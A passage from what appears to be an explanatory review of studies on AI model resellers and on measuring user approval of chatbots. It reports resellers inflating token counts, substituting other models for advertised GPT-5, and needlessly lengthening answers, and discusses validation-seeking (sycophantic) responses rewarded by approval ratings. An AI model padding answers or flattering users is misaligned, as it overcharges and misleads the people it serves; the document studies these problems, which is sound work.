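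That check compared the bill with the number of tokens the seller reported, so it could not detect an inflated count. One of the eight resellers with a correct bill reported about 365,000 output tokens, while OpenAI reported about 201,000 for the same questions. Longer answers, a miscount or a different model could each explain the difference.

Some resellers may have supplied a different model from the one they advertised. Lin and colleagues trained software to recognise models by how they answer. It identified 97 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 as GPT-5, but only 13 per cent of the answers that one reseller sold under that name. If the software was right, that reseller's customers paid for GPT-5 and got a different model. The results cover only ten anonymous companies at one point in time, and a reseller that adds its own instructions to customers' questions might also make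 a genuine model harder to recognise.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on needlessly long answers. Its audit involves sending the same question twice, the second time with a request for a fuller answer. The second answer is normally much longer, but the request adds little if something has already stretched the first. Seven of the 15 third-party services tested, all selling OpenAI models, showed this suspicious pattern.

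In controlled tests the audit raised false alarms less than 2 per cent of the time on average, so seven flagged services out of 15 is far more than chance would produce. But those tests used four openly available models, and the 15 services sold none of them. All four services offering the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, while all seven flagged services offered newer models, and six of the seven scored exactly the minimum for a flag. Newer models may respond differently to a request for more detail. However, services advertising the same model sometimes got different results, which the model alone cannot explain.

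Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that a flag does not prove intent. They also count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even if the seller believes the change improves them. A sincere reseller who likes thorough answers would therefore be like the garage owner who distrusts gaskets.

These studies therefore measured overcharging by resellers, on prices that a careful customer could check. None of them found a developer misreporting its hidden tokens, but that is weak evidence that it does not happen, because customers can see so little.

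### Random assignment, raters and follow-up

The Claude study had no random assignment. Users chose what to ask and how to ask it, so people who seek validation may differ in many ways from those who don't. OpenAI's user trial compared two models, and companies normally assign users at random in such tests, but the trial measured only approval. A developer could add another outcome to the same trial, for example by having tax advisers check a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the ratings. A customer-support service could record whether people had to come back about the same problem.

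Collecting more ratings does little to correct self-selection. Half a million rated conversations give a precise average for the users who choose to rate, which may be quite different from the average for everyone else. Asking a random sample of users for ratings, as hospitals do with patients, would be better, although some would not reply.

The independent judgments were also weak evidence. In one case a Claude model graded conversations with Claude, and in the other a few staff members had a feeling they could not quite explain. Both are more informative than approval alone, but much less informative than the known faults that researchers put in the German laptops.

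The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of follow-up. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with her problem, and that harm which builds up over weeks may not show in any single session. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they could detect regret only when a user expressed it later in the same conversation. They cite two randomised trials of longer use of AI systems, neither of which found a clear lasting benefit to users' well-being.
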